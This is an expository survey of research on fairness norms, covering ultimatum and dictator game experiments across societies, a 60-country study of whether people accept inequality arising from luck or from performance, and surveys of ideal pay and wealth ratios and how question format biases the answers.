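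Gurven and Winking ran 20 such tests, on behaviour including food sharing, visiting and serving home-brewed beer. Two were significant at the 10 per cent level. People who shared more of their food offered more in the ultimatum game, and people who often drank other households' beer gave less as dictators. Chance would produce about two such results in 20 tests, and neither was still significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers calculated that a moderate link, with a correlation of 0.4, should have produced about 13 significant results, and a weak one of 0.2 about five. The study is therefore good evidence against a moderate link, but the samples were too small to exclude a weak one.

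The games only partly explain this, because helpfulness outside them was not consistent either. Of the 15 pairs of everyday measures, only digging the well and serving beer to visitors were reliably related. Some of the reasons were practical. For example, none of the 14 men who lived near the main river, at least 20 minutes' walk from the well, worked on it. People's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games did correlate with each other, so the games seem to measure something consistent, but it may have little to do with everyday help such as digging the well.

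Everyday sharing doesn't reliably predict offers in the ultimatum game, even when whole societies are compared. The Aché and the Hadza both share food widely, but Aché proposers offered far more.

### A dictator game at a bus stop

Players who are anonymous to each other still know that a researcher is studying them. In a 2013 study, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested what dictators do when they don't know they are being studied. According to the blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, one actor stood near a person waiting alone at a Las Vegas bus stop and turned away to take a phone call. A second actor hurried past, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person 20 dollars in casino chips. The chips made the story believable because they are of little use to someone leaving Las Vegas.

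In one version the second actor said nothing about sharing. In another he mentioned that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people in these two versions gave away any chips. If one person in 20 were inclined to share, the chance of finding no sharers among 60 people would be less than 5 per cent.

In a third version, the researchers approached people at the same kind of bus stop and openly invited them to take part in a study. *Are all dictator game results artifacts?*, an online discussion of the experiment, quotes the procedure. Participants divided the chips between envelopes marked KEEP and GIVE, then added fake chips until both felt about the same, which hid their choice from the researcher. Most gave something, as dictators do in laboratories, and they could not have done so to protect their reputation with the researcher. More likely, being in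 a study and holding an envelope marked GIVE made them think that giving was the point.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. In a comment on Decision Science News, Guido Biele objected that a laboratory introduces the recipient as someone who also turned up and might have a claim on the money. The man at the bus stop was a stranger nearby, and sharing with him meant starting a conversation with someone who had been on the phone. The study shows that people don't routinely share windfalls with bystanders, but it can't show that they would ignore a person with an equal claim.

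People sometimes give even when they don't know they are in an experiment. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, ran another dictator game on unsuspecting people and reports a large degree of generosity. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had the same participants play several versions of the dictator game and face two real situations. The game predicted their behaviour in the field much better when it included details of the field situation. These studies suggest that dictators respond strongly to what seems to be expected of them in a setting, so a gift in one setting is a poor guide to giving in another.

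### Villages of one people

The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace questioned whether the differences between societies were cultural. If an ethnic group shares a norm of fairness, its villages should divide money in similar ways. According to Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*, they invited 340 people in 21 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a forest people of central India who share a language, to play the ultimatum game. The most common offer was half. The Dish's *What’s Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that some villages offered around 30 per cent and others as much as 70. Responders refused only five offers, so fear of refusal can't account for the high ones unless proposers badly misjudged the risk. Lamba and Mace argued that what looks like a cultural norm may come from individuals' responses to their local circumstances.

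Other studies also find large differences within a single people. The Agta, foragers in the Philippines, played a game in which each person chose how much rice to keep. They kept 63 per cent on average, but camp averages ranged from 27 to 100 per cent. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* attributes 43 per cent of the total variation to differences between camps, and people in camps with stable membership gave more. *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City* (Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill, 2011) reports that dictators in an affluent neighbourhood of Newcastle upon Tyne gave nearly half on average, while those in a deprived one gave about a tenth. That gap is wider than the range of average dictator gifts across the 15 populations in the second round of fieldwork.

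*Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2012) replies to a study by Lamba and Mace that used a public goods game and a game with salt. In the second round of Henrich and colleagues' own experiments, 11 of the 16 sites included more than one community, so they could separate differences between sites from differences between communities within a site. The table gives each as a percentage of all the variation among individuals.

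| Game | Between populations | Between communities of one population |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator gifts | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Third-party game offers | 10.0% | 4.3% |

This is a good answer for the ultimatum game, where populations differ from each other far more than communities within a population do. It is less convincing for dictator gifts, where nearly a third of the differences between communities are between communities of the same population. The figures are also averages over many sites. Among the Tsimane', differences between villages account for 13 per cent of the variation in ultimatum offers and 27 per cent in the public goods game, and Henrich and colleagues agree that communities differ most in the smallest societies.

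A difference between villages may be cultural if each village has its own customs. Kohler (2013), in *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe*, compared 6 traditional villages with 14 that settlers had founded almost two decades earlier under the government's land reforms. He estimated a stronger concern for fairness in the new villages, where strangers had needed to cooperate to start again. That need may have shaped their customs, but the families who chose to move might also have been different to begin with.

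### The case for the games

Henrich and colleagues, who defend the games, argue that people learn norms for particular situations, and that a game brings out the norm for the situation it resembles rather than measuring a fixed amount of generosity. The Orma, for instance, gave in the public goods game as they would to a *harambee*. This would explain why offers fail to predict who digs a well, since an anonymous division of cash resembles a market deal and digging a well does not. Where a game resembles nothing familiar, as Henrich and colleagues suggest may be true for the Pahari Korwa, kinship, age and circumstances have more influence, and results differ between villages.

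This reply can fit almost any result, because defenders can say that the game brought out a norm when offers are uniform and that it did not when they are scattered. Gurven and Winking give an example of how easy it is to find an explanation afterwards. In 1999 the Tsimane' village of Cachuela made the lowest contributions in a public goods game, which was puzzling because its people visited, worked and shared together more than most. Two years later the village split up after a violent fight, and the low contributions then looked like a sign of distrust. To test the defenders' account, researchers would need to measure what people think the game is about, and what they expect of each other, before seeing how they play. Paid guesses are well suited to this.

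Defenders also reply that the results don't depend on fine details of procedure. Henrich and colleagues report that raising the stakes by up to 25 times changes ultimatum offers by only 1 or 2 per cent of the sum. But Novakova and Flegr (2013) tested a wider range in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, asking 524 Czech students about hypothetical sums from about 1 to 10,000 dollars. Both the shares the students offered and the minimum they would accept depended on the amount.

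*Experimenting with Social Norms*, the book on the second round of fieldwork, defends real payment because it focuses attention and discourages empty claims. At very low stakes, payment seems to make little difference. For *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) randomly assigned 1,195 online participants to divide a real pound, a pound with a one in ten chance of being paid, or an imaginary one. Average gifts were about the same, though gifts of imaginary money varied less.

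The evidence on anonymity is also mixed. Tsimane' dictators in the nine villages gave about the same in public as in private, but Sircar and colleagues found that proposers in Sierra Leone offered more when they knew who the responder was. *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk* (Howe, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) reports a public goods game with a risk of losses, played in villages on Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, in which sharing increased when players could build reputations. In at least some places, then, anonymous games leave out something that matters in ordinary sharing.

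### What an offer can show

Refusals are the evidence least affected by these criticisms, because someone who only wanted to maximise their income wouldn't turn down money in a game played once. Accepting an offer is weaker evidence that a person considers it fair. Gurven and Winking suggest that the Tsimane' rarely punish low offers because they don't think a low offer breaks any rule, but people might also accept an offer they consider unfair because they need the money or dislike confrontation.

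Average offers also differ between societies, but they measure something narrower than fairness. They show how people divide a cash windfall when a researcher asks them to, which depends partly on what they think others expect. Neither an individual's offer nor a society's average reliably measures how much people share in daily life.

An even offer is evidence of a rule of equal shares only if people still give half in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, or if they know that others would disapprove of a smaller offer. By this standard the evidence is better for rural Missouri, where dictators gave nearly half, than for Lamalera, where nobody played the dictator game. Even when the standard is met, it is unclear whether people value the equal split or only comply with it. Fehr and Wu consider it largely settled that people have real preferences about fairness, but say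 that researchers know very little about when people come to hold a norm as their own.

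## Whether inequality from luck and from performance is accepted in 60 countries

Players in a standard ultimatum or dictator game have not earned the money they divide, so almost every idea of fairness recommends an even split. People have more to disagree about when one person has produced more than another or been luckier. Economists often study that disagreement by asking spectators to divide money between other people.

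James Konow's accountability principle ties fair rewards to the contributions people control. In an early experiment of this kind, which he published in 2000, students in Los Angeles divided earnings between two people who had done a task, knowing how much each had produced. They mostly divided the money in proportion to output, consistent with equity. So adults can treat earned money quite differently from a windfall, though this experiment tested only a narrow group, American students.

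### Three views of a fair gap

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Alexander Cappelen, Astri Drange Hole, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden separated choice from luck in an experiment with students. Each student decided how much to invest. The experimenters then multiplied the investment by a rate of return the student had not chosen, paired the students, and asked each to divide the pair's total.

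Suppose A invests 100 at a return of 4 and B invests 200 at a return of 1. A produces 400 and B produces 200, so there is 600 to divide. An egalitarian, who accepts no inequality, gives each of them 300. A libertarian, who accepts inequality from both choice and luck, gives A 400 and B 200. A meritocrat, who accepts inequality from choice but not from luck, ignores the rates of return. Since B invested twice as much as A, the meritocrat gives B 400 and A 200.

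These students had a stake in the division, so an A who kept 400 might have been a libertarian or just greedy. But each student divided money with several partners, so the researchers could use all the choices to estimate how many students held each view while allowing for self-interest. They found that a substantial share held each of the three views.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden removed self-interest by using spectators, recruited from the general populations of the United States and Norway. Pairs of workers did a job on an online platform, after which one worker had 6 dollars and the other had nothing. Spectators could redistribute as much of the money as they liked. Some learned that a lottery had decided who got the money, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group learned that a lottery had decided it and that for every 2 dollars they took from one worker,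 the other would get 1.

Implemented inequality is the gap between the two final payments divided by their sum, so it is 1 if one person gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing, and 0 if they get the same amount. Americans left an average inequality of about 0.36 when a lottery had decided the earnings and 0.56 when performance had. Norwegians left less inequality than Americans in all three treatments, and their average was about 0.15 higher after performance than after a lottery. The cost of redistribution made almost no difference in either country.

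The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but many more Americans were libertarians and many more Norwegians were egalitarians. Americans' greater tolerance of inequality in this experiment had more to do with accepting the results of luck, despite their reputation for rewarding merit. Barr and Miller (2019) note in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance* that highly educated Americans accepted significantly more inequality than less educated ones. In Norway the less educated accepted more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

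### One decision in 60 countries

Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden ran the three treatments in 60 countries that together have about 80 per cent of the world's population. They added the experiment to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, which surveys nationally representative samples, and published the results as *Fairness across the world* in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. About 65,800 people took part, with at least 1,000 in each country, 3,000 in India and more than 3,600 in China.

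All the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, so spectators in Malawi and Canada judged the same sort of people. The researchers adjusted the 6 dollars to local prices. According to the preregistration of *Fairness across the world*, the workers knew that a third party would set their pay beyond a small fee, and the spectators knew that their choice would have real consequences. A computer randomly assigned each spectator to one of the three treatments.

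Unlike the Americans and Norwegians in the earlier study, these spectators had only three options. The table gives the payments to the two workers in dollars.

| Spectator's choice | Luck or performance | Luck, costly redistribution | Implemented inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 1 |
| Narrow it | 4.50 and 1.50 | 3.60 and 1.20 | 0.5 |
| Close it | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

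Spectators left an average inequality of 0.366 when a lottery had decided who got the money and 0.678 when performance had, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. With a lottery and costly redistribution, the average was 0.417. Performance therefore raised inequality by 85 per cent, and the cost of redistribution raised it by 14 per cent. Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, warns against reading the 85 per cent as the share of people who support unequal pay, because it compares two averages.

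The researchers use a simple model to explain how the cost should matter. Let y be the income of the worker who started with nothing, m the income that the spectator thinks would be fair for that worker, and c the cost of redistribution. The spectator chooses y to maximise:

V(y) = −β(y − m)² − (c × y)²

The first term is a penalty for departing from the fair amount, the second is a penalty for wasting money, and β is the weight on fairness relative to efficiency. When redistribution wastes no money, c is 0 and the spectator chooses y = m, so the researchers interpret choices in the luck and performance treatments as what spectators consider fair. When each dollar received wastes another dollar, c is 1 and the best choice is y = m × β / (β + 1). In that case, a spectator who thinks 2 dollars is fair would ideally give 1.60 dollars if β is 4 and nothing if β is 0.

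Closing the gap in the costly treatment destroyed 2 of the 6 dollars, so a rise in inequality of only 0.051 suggests that most spectators put a lot of weight on fairness. Only about a third of the 60 countries showed a clear increase. This fits poorly with a long tradition in economics that justifies inequality mainly by the waste involved in removing it. But the experiment tests only the effect of money lost in the transfer, not how people would react if they expected a tax to make others work less.

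In a similar decision, MBA students in the United States left more inequality than the American public did: 0.43 against 0.36 after a lottery, and 0.62 against 0.56 when performance had decided the outcome. The students also cared about waste, leaving 0.20 more inequality when redistribution had a cost. People who are likely to run companies may therefore weigh fairness against efficiency differently from the people who work for them.

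### From choices to shares of the population

Each spectator in the 60 countries made only one decision. Someone who left 6 dollars with the more productive worker could be a meritocrat or a libertarian, and the researchers had no second choice to tell them which. They could still estimate how common each view was by comparing groups:

- libertarians = the share who accept inequality when luck decided
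- egalitarians = the share who divide equally even when performance decided
- meritocrats = the share who accept inequality when performance decided, minus the share who accept it when luck decided

Suppose that 30 per cent of one group leave a pay gap between two workers in place when a lottery decided it, 75 per cent of another group leave it when performance decided it, and everyone else divides the money equally. Libertarians are then 30 per cent of the population. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about 30 per cent of the second group should also be libertarians, and the other 45 per cent who left the gap are meritocrats. The remaining 25 per cent, who divided equally even though one worker had done better, are egalitarians.

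The subtraction works only if nobody accepts a gap from luck while rejecting the same gap from performance. That view would be unusual, but someone might hold it because they think a lottery treats both workers alike and a contest humiliates the loser. If 5 per cent of people in the example held this view, the same data would imply 25 per cent libertarians, 50 per cent meritocrats and 20 per cent egalitarians.

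Rutar (2026) reports in *The world's inequality paradox* that the researchers estimated 37 per cent of people across the 60 countries were meritocrats, 37 per cent libertarians and 27 per cent egalitarians (rounded figures). Nearly three quarters of people therefore accept a gap that comes from performance, but only about half of those would reject it if it came from luck.

In a country with 1,000 respondents, the estimated share of meritocrats comes from comparing two groups of about 330 people each, so it is uncertain by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points either way. Canada had the highest estimated share, at 70 per cent, followed by Australia at 68 and Italy at 65. We can't rank those three with any confidence, but they certainly differ from China, where the researchers classed 71 per cent of people as libertarians. Vietnam and Uganda had the next highest shares of libertarians, at 64 and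 63 per cent.

### Norway, the United States, India and China

In 2020 the researchers presented early results that ranked all 60 countries. The table shows the ranks of four of them. In the first two columns, 1 is the country whose spectators left the least inequality. In the third, 1 is the country where performance made the least difference.

| Country | Luck | Performance | Increase from luck to performance |
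|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Norwegians objected to inequality from luck more than people in any other country, but basing it on performance increased their acceptance more than it did in all but three countries. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden concludes that "Norway isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country", which slightly overstates the evidence. Even when performance determined the earnings, Norwegians left less inequality than people in most countries, and the earlier study had found many more egalitarians in Norway than in the United States. Americans responded more to performance than Norwegians in the earlier study but less in the later one, perhaps because the earlier study let spectators move any amount, while the later one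 made them pick one of three divisions.

Americans ranked near the middle in accepting inequality from luck and near the top in accepting inequality from performance. The Chinese ranked at or near the top on both. Indians accepted inequality from luck more readily than almost anyone but ranked in the middle on performance, so whether the winner had earned the money mattered less to them than to people in any other country.

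The contrast between Norway and China also appears when the people being rewarded are children rather than adults working on an American website. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided how to reward two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise the rewards. Children in the two countries already differ in much the same way by the age of five.

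Countries disagree much more about whether inequality from luck is fair than about whether inequality from performance is. *Fairness across the world* (2025 working paper) attributes most of the variation in fairness views to the disagreement over luck. The same pattern appears between members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and other countries. People outside the OECD accept more inequality from luck than people in it, but less inequality from performance.

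### Is meritocracy a Western idea?

Much of the earlier research on earned and unearned money came from Western countries, so merit could be prominent in that research because of where the researchers worked. Tungodden says that meritocracy is a Western idea, not a global one, and the working paper finds it most common in the West.

The early ranking gives some support to the claim that people in Western countries draw a sharper line between luck and performance, but there are large exceptions. Performance made the most difference in Canada, Australia, Portugal, Norway, the Netherlands and Italy. The next four countries were Egypt, Greece, Turkey and Jordan, all ahead of the United States. Germany was 28th from the bottom and Spain 22nd, behind Rwanda, Ethiopia and Peru.

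National income predicts the share of meritocrats somewhat better. Across the 60 countries, that share has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of income per head, so income accounts for nearly 40 per cent of its variance. Within countries, richer people are also more often meritocrats. Almås adds, in AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, that the countries where the view is common tend to be more democratic, more equal and more individualistic. According to Rutar, moving from the most collectivist to the most individualist country is associated with a rise of about 40 percentage points in the share of meritocrats and a fall of about 30 in the share of libertarians.

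Rich countries also tend to be democratic and individualistic, and 60 countries are too few to separate these influences with much confidence. A correlation cannot show whether living under institutions that reward performance leads people to think such rewards are fair, or whether people who already think so build such institutions.

Experiments that change people's circumstances give better evidence of cause. Pamela Jakiela and colleagues combined a laboratory experiment with a randomised education programme for young women in Kenya, and found some evidence that doing better academically made participants more meritocratic. Alessandra Cassar and Arnd Klein had participants compete in a tournament and then divide money between others, and the losers gave more to people who had lost in similar situations. Abigail Barr, Luis Miller and Paloma Ubeda found that people who had been unemployed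 were less willing to acknowledge what others had earned. These results suggest that fairness views respond to experience, which makes it less likely that they are fixed features of a national culture, but they are not evidence about why China differs from Norway.

### What people believe about luck

The spectators knew why one worker had the money, but citizens thinking about real incomes have to guess. So the researchers asked how far respondents agreed, from 1 to 5, that one of the main reasons the rich in their country are richer than the poor is that they have had more luck in life. They asked similar questions about hard work, inborn ability, family opportunities, selfishness, crime, patience and willingness to take risks. Each person answered a random selection of the questions.

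Averaged over the 60 countries, hard work and ability ranked as the least important causes of wealth, and respondents leaned slightly towards disagreeing that either was a main reason. Family opportunities ranked first both inside and outside the OECD, while crime ranked higher outside it and luck ranked higher inside it. So in countries where most people would accept a gap that the winner had earned, many people doubt that the rich earned their wealth. Rutar calls this a paradox, but it makes sense if people who care whether a fortune was earned also look harder at where fortunes come from.

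Fairness views and beliefs about causes each help predict whether a person wants the government to reduce inequality. People who left less inequality in the experiment wanted more redistribution. So did people who put wealth down to family background, luck, crime or selfishness, while those who put it down to hard work wanted less. In the early analysis the two were uncorrelated, which means that knowing whether someone accepted the lottery's result gives no clue to what that person thinks made the rich rich. Meritocrats can therefore disagree about tax among themselves, as Cappelen and Tungodden point out in a 2026 comment that Folkestad (2026) describes in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*

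People also tended to redistribute less in the experiment if their governments permit more inequality. South Africans, who live in one of the most unequal countries in the world, redistributed little between the two workers, and Norwegians redistributed most. This match is striking for a decision about only 6 dollars. But Tungodden and his colleagues can't say whether tolerance of inequality keeps a country unequal or living in an unequal country makes people more tolerant of it.

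### What it means to leave the gap alone

The label "libertarian" is the weakest part of the classification. It covers everyone who left the lottery's result unchanged, and people might do that for several reasons that have little to do with thinking it fair.

China is the clearest case, because its people's survey answers are not what a population that is 71 per cent libertarian ought to give. *Inequality acceptance in China*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes a survey comparing China with the United States and Germany. People in China called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, much as Americans did. Their support for government redistribution was well above the American level and about equal to the German one.

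Many Chinese spectators may have thought the lottery's outcome unfair, or at least less fair than a reward for work, but not thought it was their place to overrule it. That would reconcile the two results. A person can want the state to redistribute and still feel uncomfortable about taking 3 dollars from a stranger. The experiment can't distinguish this reluctance from a belief that the inequality is fair. If 10 per cent of spectators left the payments alone whatever they were told, because they didn't want to interfere, the formulas would count all of them as libertarians. If reluctance to interfere varies between countries, it accounts for part of the estimated difference in fairness views.

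Spectators may also understand luck differently. Tungodden points out that in some cultures luck does not exist, because everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who thinks that fate or God chose the winner will not see the result of a lottery as arbitrary. The researchers plan to study the link with religion, but it is not yet known how much of the acceptance of inequality from luck in India or China is approval of an arbitrary outcome.

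A lottery is also only one kind of luck. Both workers had the same chance of winning, and someone who reasonably thinks the result of a fair draw should stand might still object strongly to other unequal luck, such as being born to rich parents. The researchers chose a case with no unfair procedure to isolate the outcome, but this makes their results a poor guide to what people think of inheritance or discrimination.

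In the performance treatment, the 6 dollars went to the more productive worker, however small the margin. Suppose the two workers finished 12 and 11 tasks. Equity would give them about 3.13 and 2.87 dollars, and the closest of the three available divisions is 3 and 3. A strict believer in proportional shares would choose that division, and the researchers would count that person as an egalitarian. The treatment therefore measures whether people accept merit as a reason for getting more, not whether they want shares in proportion to contribution. It can't show that meritocrats in Canada and Konow's students in Los Angeles had the same rule in mind.

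Performance also combines effort with talent, which people do not choose, and the accountability principle would reward only the effort. NHH's *The Talent Paradox* (2026) reports that Americans in a large survey accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after the researchers adjusted for how much control respondents think people have over each. Many people classed as meritocrats in the experiment may therefore be rewarding success itself rather than the choices that led to it.

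Outside the laboratory, the cause of a gap is usually uncertain. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, studied how this affects meritocrats. If a spectator knows only that the winner was equally likely to have been decided by lottery or by performance, there is a 75 per cent chance that the winner is the more productive worker, because performance decides half the cases and the lottery picks the better worker in half of the rest. Two meritocrats with this same information may still divide the 6 dollars differently. One may leave the gap because the winner probably did better, while the other may narrow it because there was an even chance that the money was unearned.

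Some people hold none of the three views. After a lottery, an egalitarian and a meritocrat should both split the money 3 and 3, and a libertarian should leave it at 6 and 0. None of them has a reason to choose 4.50 and 1.50. A spectator who chooses that split may think that the lucky worker deserves something for winning but that the other shouldn't go home with nothing, an ordinary opinion that the classification leaves out.

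## What pay and wealth gaps people say they want

The spectators in the 60-country experiment judged a single gap of 6 dollars between two strangers. Surveys can ask about gaps that people live with, such as the one between a company chairman's pay and a factory worker's. But respondents give up nothing by answering one way or another, and many don't know enough about what chairmen and factory workers earn to give a sensible answer.

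### Pay in 40 countries

Most of the evidence on pay comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams in dozens of countries put the same questions to representative samples of adults. Its inequality surveys ran in 1987, 1992, 1999, 2009 and 2019. Respondents say what they think people in various jobs earn, in their own currency, and then what those people should earn. Researchers turn the answers into ratios:

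- estimated ratio = what a chairman earns ÷ what an unskilled factory worker earns
- ideal ratio = what a chairman should earn ÷ what an unskilled factory worker should earn

If a respondent thinks a chairman earns 500,000 dollars and a factory worker 25,000, the estimated pay ratio is 20. If the same respondent thinks the two should earn 240,000 and 30,000 dollars, the ideal ratio is 8.

Kiatpongsan and Norton (2014), in *How Much (More) Should CEOs Make?*, analysed the 2009 survey of 55,238 people in 40 countries. The median respondent thought that the chairman of a large national company earned 10 times as much as an unskilled worker and should earn 4.6 times as much. For cabinet ministers the figures were 8.3 and 3.6. The ideal ratio was smaller than the estimated one in all 40 countries, and among rich and poor, young and old, and supporters of left-wing and right-wing parties. But the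 median ideal ratio ranged from 2 in Denmark to 20 in Taiwan.

Kiatpongsan and Norton found real pay figures for 16 of the countries, and in all of them the real ratio was higher than people thought. Americans estimated about 30 and wanted about 7, while the real ratio was 354. The figure of 354 is the average pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, divided by the pay of an average worker. Pedersen and Mutz (2018), in *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality*, point out that respondents were asked about a chairman, who in European firms is often a different person from the chief executive, and about an unskilled worker rather than an average one. These mismatches make the comparison loose, but they can hardly explain the gap between 30 and 354.

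### The 2019 survey

Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, analysed the newest round, with 51,582 people in 34 countries. In 24 of them, the median ideal ratio of a chairman's pay to a factory worker's was 5 or below. The table gives ideal ratios to a factory worker's pay for eight countries. Nine in ten respondents gave an answer no higher than the figure in the second column.

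| Country | Chairman, median | Chairman, 90th percentile | Doctor, median | Cabinet minister, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Denmark | 2.3 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Great Britain | 5.0 | 20.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 41.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| United States | 6.3 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| India | 8.0 | 30.4 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| South Africa | 8.9 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Taiwan | 16.7 | 142.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

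Bechert and Osberg argue that most people almost everywhere want similar, small gaps, and that countries differ mainly in the views of a minority who want larger ones. Differences between countries accounted for only 4.9 per cent of the variation in ideal ratios among all respondents. The fifth of respondents in each country who wanted the largest gaps accounted for most of the rest.

That calculation squares each answer's distance from the average, so a few extreme answers dominate it. If 99 people say 5 and one says 1,000, that one answer accounts for 99 per cent of the variation. The percentiles are better evidence. Excluding the highest and lowest tenth of countries, the median ideal ratio ranges from 2.7 to 7.5 and the 90th percentile from 6.4 to 32.1. The median therefore differs between countries by a factor of about 3 and the 90th percentile by a factor of about 5, so the inegalitarian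 minorities differ more, but the majorities differ too.

The median American and Scandinavian answers on how many times a factory worker's pay a chairman should earn differ by a factor of about 3. Applied to the 43,750 dollars that the median American factory worker got in 2024, the American answer puts a chairman's pay at about 276,000 dollars and the Scandinavian answer at about 100,000. The median chief executive of a listed American company received 16.2 million, about 372 times the factory worker's pay. Bechert and Osberg call the difference between Americans and Scandinavians small compared with the real gap, though it would nearly triple the salary of a chairman on 100,000 dollars.

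Bechert and Osberg also doubt that national cultures, such as American individualism, explain the differences. If people in a country generally tolerated unequal pay, they should do so for every highly paid job. Americans wanted a much larger gap than Danes did between chairmen and factory workers, but both thought that a cabinet minister should earn 2.5 times as much as a factory worker. Taiwan differs greatly from other countries on chairmen but not on doctors or ministers. However, Americans also accepted a larger gap for doctors, and Bechert and Osberg suspect that answers about ministers partly reflect what people think of politicians.

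In nearly every country, fewer than one respondent in 20 wanted a chairman and a factory worker to be paid equally. But the median ideal ratio between the pay of a shop assistant and a factory worker was between 0.9 and 1.2 in every country, so the typical respondent wanted these two ordinary jobs to be paid equally or nearly so.

### Wealth, one fifth at a time

Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes, and is usually harder to observe than pay. For *Building a Better America*, Norton and Ariely (2011) surveyed 5,522 Americans online in December 2005. Respondents estimated the percentage of the country's wealth owned by each fifth of the population, from richest to poorest, and then gave the percentages they thought ideal.

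On average, respondents thought that the richest fifth owned about 59 per cent of the wealth, when it owned about 84 per cent. They said it should ideally own 32 per cent. People again wanted a smaller gap than they believed existed, but not full equality, which would give the richest fifth 20 per cent. Voters for George W. Bush and for John Kerry, the Republican and Democratic candidates in 2004, gave only slightly different answers.

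In a separate task, respondents chose between unlabelled pie charts of wealth in different countries, imagining that chance would decide their place in the distribution. About 92 per cent preferred a chart based on Sweden to one showing the United States, and when the alternative was perfect equality, slightly more chose the Swedish chart than chose equality. But the "Swedish" chart showed Sweden's distribution of income, because its wealth is heavily concentrated at the top. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Americans would like the Swedish distribution of wealth.

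### Percentages or dollars

Few people have any experience of the total wealth of a fifth of the population. They may have a fair idea of how rich or poor particular households are, but they would have to convert that into percentages. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used to study inequality*, gave 100 people each group's average household wealth and asked whether they could work out each group's share.

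| Group | Average wealth | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth | $1,000,000 | 79.3% |
| Second | $200,000 | 15.9% |
| Middle | $50,000 | 4.0% |
| Fourth | $10,000 | 0.8% |
| Poorest fifth | $1,000 | 0.08% |

The groups are the same size, so each group's share is its average divided by the sum of the five averages, 1,261,000 dollars. Only nine of the 100 people got this right. The rest thought it was impossible, did not know how to do it or gave a wrong answer, typically 20 per cent for every group.

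Someone who can't convert a wealth ratio into percentage shares might start by giving each fifth of households 20 per cent, then move some wealth upwards, perhaps to 40 per cent for the richest fifth and 8 for the poorest. That answer makes the richest fifth 5 times as wealthy as the poorest, even if the person correctly pictures them as 1,000 times as wealthy. Psychologists call it anchoring when people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little.

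To test this explanation, Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, asked people about the same distributions both as percentages and as averages per household. Besides wealth, they asked about teachers' salaries, which are fairly equal, and visits to web pages, which are extremely unequal. The table shows how many times larger the top fifth's figure was than the bottom fifth's.

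| Subject | Asked as percentages | Asked as averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal wealth | 4 | 50 |
| Estimated wealth | 21 | 1,500 |
| Estimated teachers' salaries | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Estimated web page visits | 8.6 | 1,100 |

When people were asked for percentages, their answers implied that web pages were only slightly more unequal than teachers' pay. They easily distinguished the two when asked for averages instead, and their estimate of the wealth ratio was close to the real figure of roughly 1,000. Their ideal ratio was also more than twelve times as high as with percentages.

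Eriksson and Simpson then explained the inconsistency to 300 Americans and asked which typical answer better matched their own ideal. About 57 per cent chose 50 to 1 and 43 per cent chose 4 to 1, a narrow majority against the more equal ratio. Respondents could choose only between those two ratios.

Norton and Ariely (2013), in *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, replied that both questions lead to the same conclusion. People asked for percentages wanted to reduce the ratio from about 20 to 4, and people asked for averages wanted to reduce it from 1,500 to 50. Both groups wanted less inequality, but the second reduction is proportionally much larger. Norton and Ariely also suggested that percentages make people think about equality because they divide a fixed total. Eriksson and Simpson answered that this could not explain the results for web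 pages, where nobody was saying what would be fair.

The reply gives less support to Norton and Ariely's claim that Americans agree across party lines. When Eriksson and Simpson asked for percentages, the median ideal ratio was 3 among liberals and 5 among conservatives, but when they asked for averages, it was 50 and 200. Much of the agreement seems to have arisen because both groups found the percentage question too hard.

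### Anchors and multiples in the pay questions

Pedersen and Mutz criticize the ISSP ratios partly because respondents name the pay they think people get just before they name the pay people should get, so the first figure can anchor the second. Suppose A and B both think the ratio of chairmen's pay to workers' pay should be halved. A believes the ratio is 50 and B believes it is 10, so A's ideal is 25 and B's is 5. A researcher who looks only at the ideals will conclude that A tolerates far more inequality.

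Anchoring can also hide disagreement. In Kiatpongsan and Norton's data, the median ideal ratio was 4.7 among people who strongly agreed that income differences were too large and 4.8 among those who strongly disagreed. But the first group's median estimate of the current ratio was 12.5 and the second group's was 6.7, so the first group wanted a much bigger cut.
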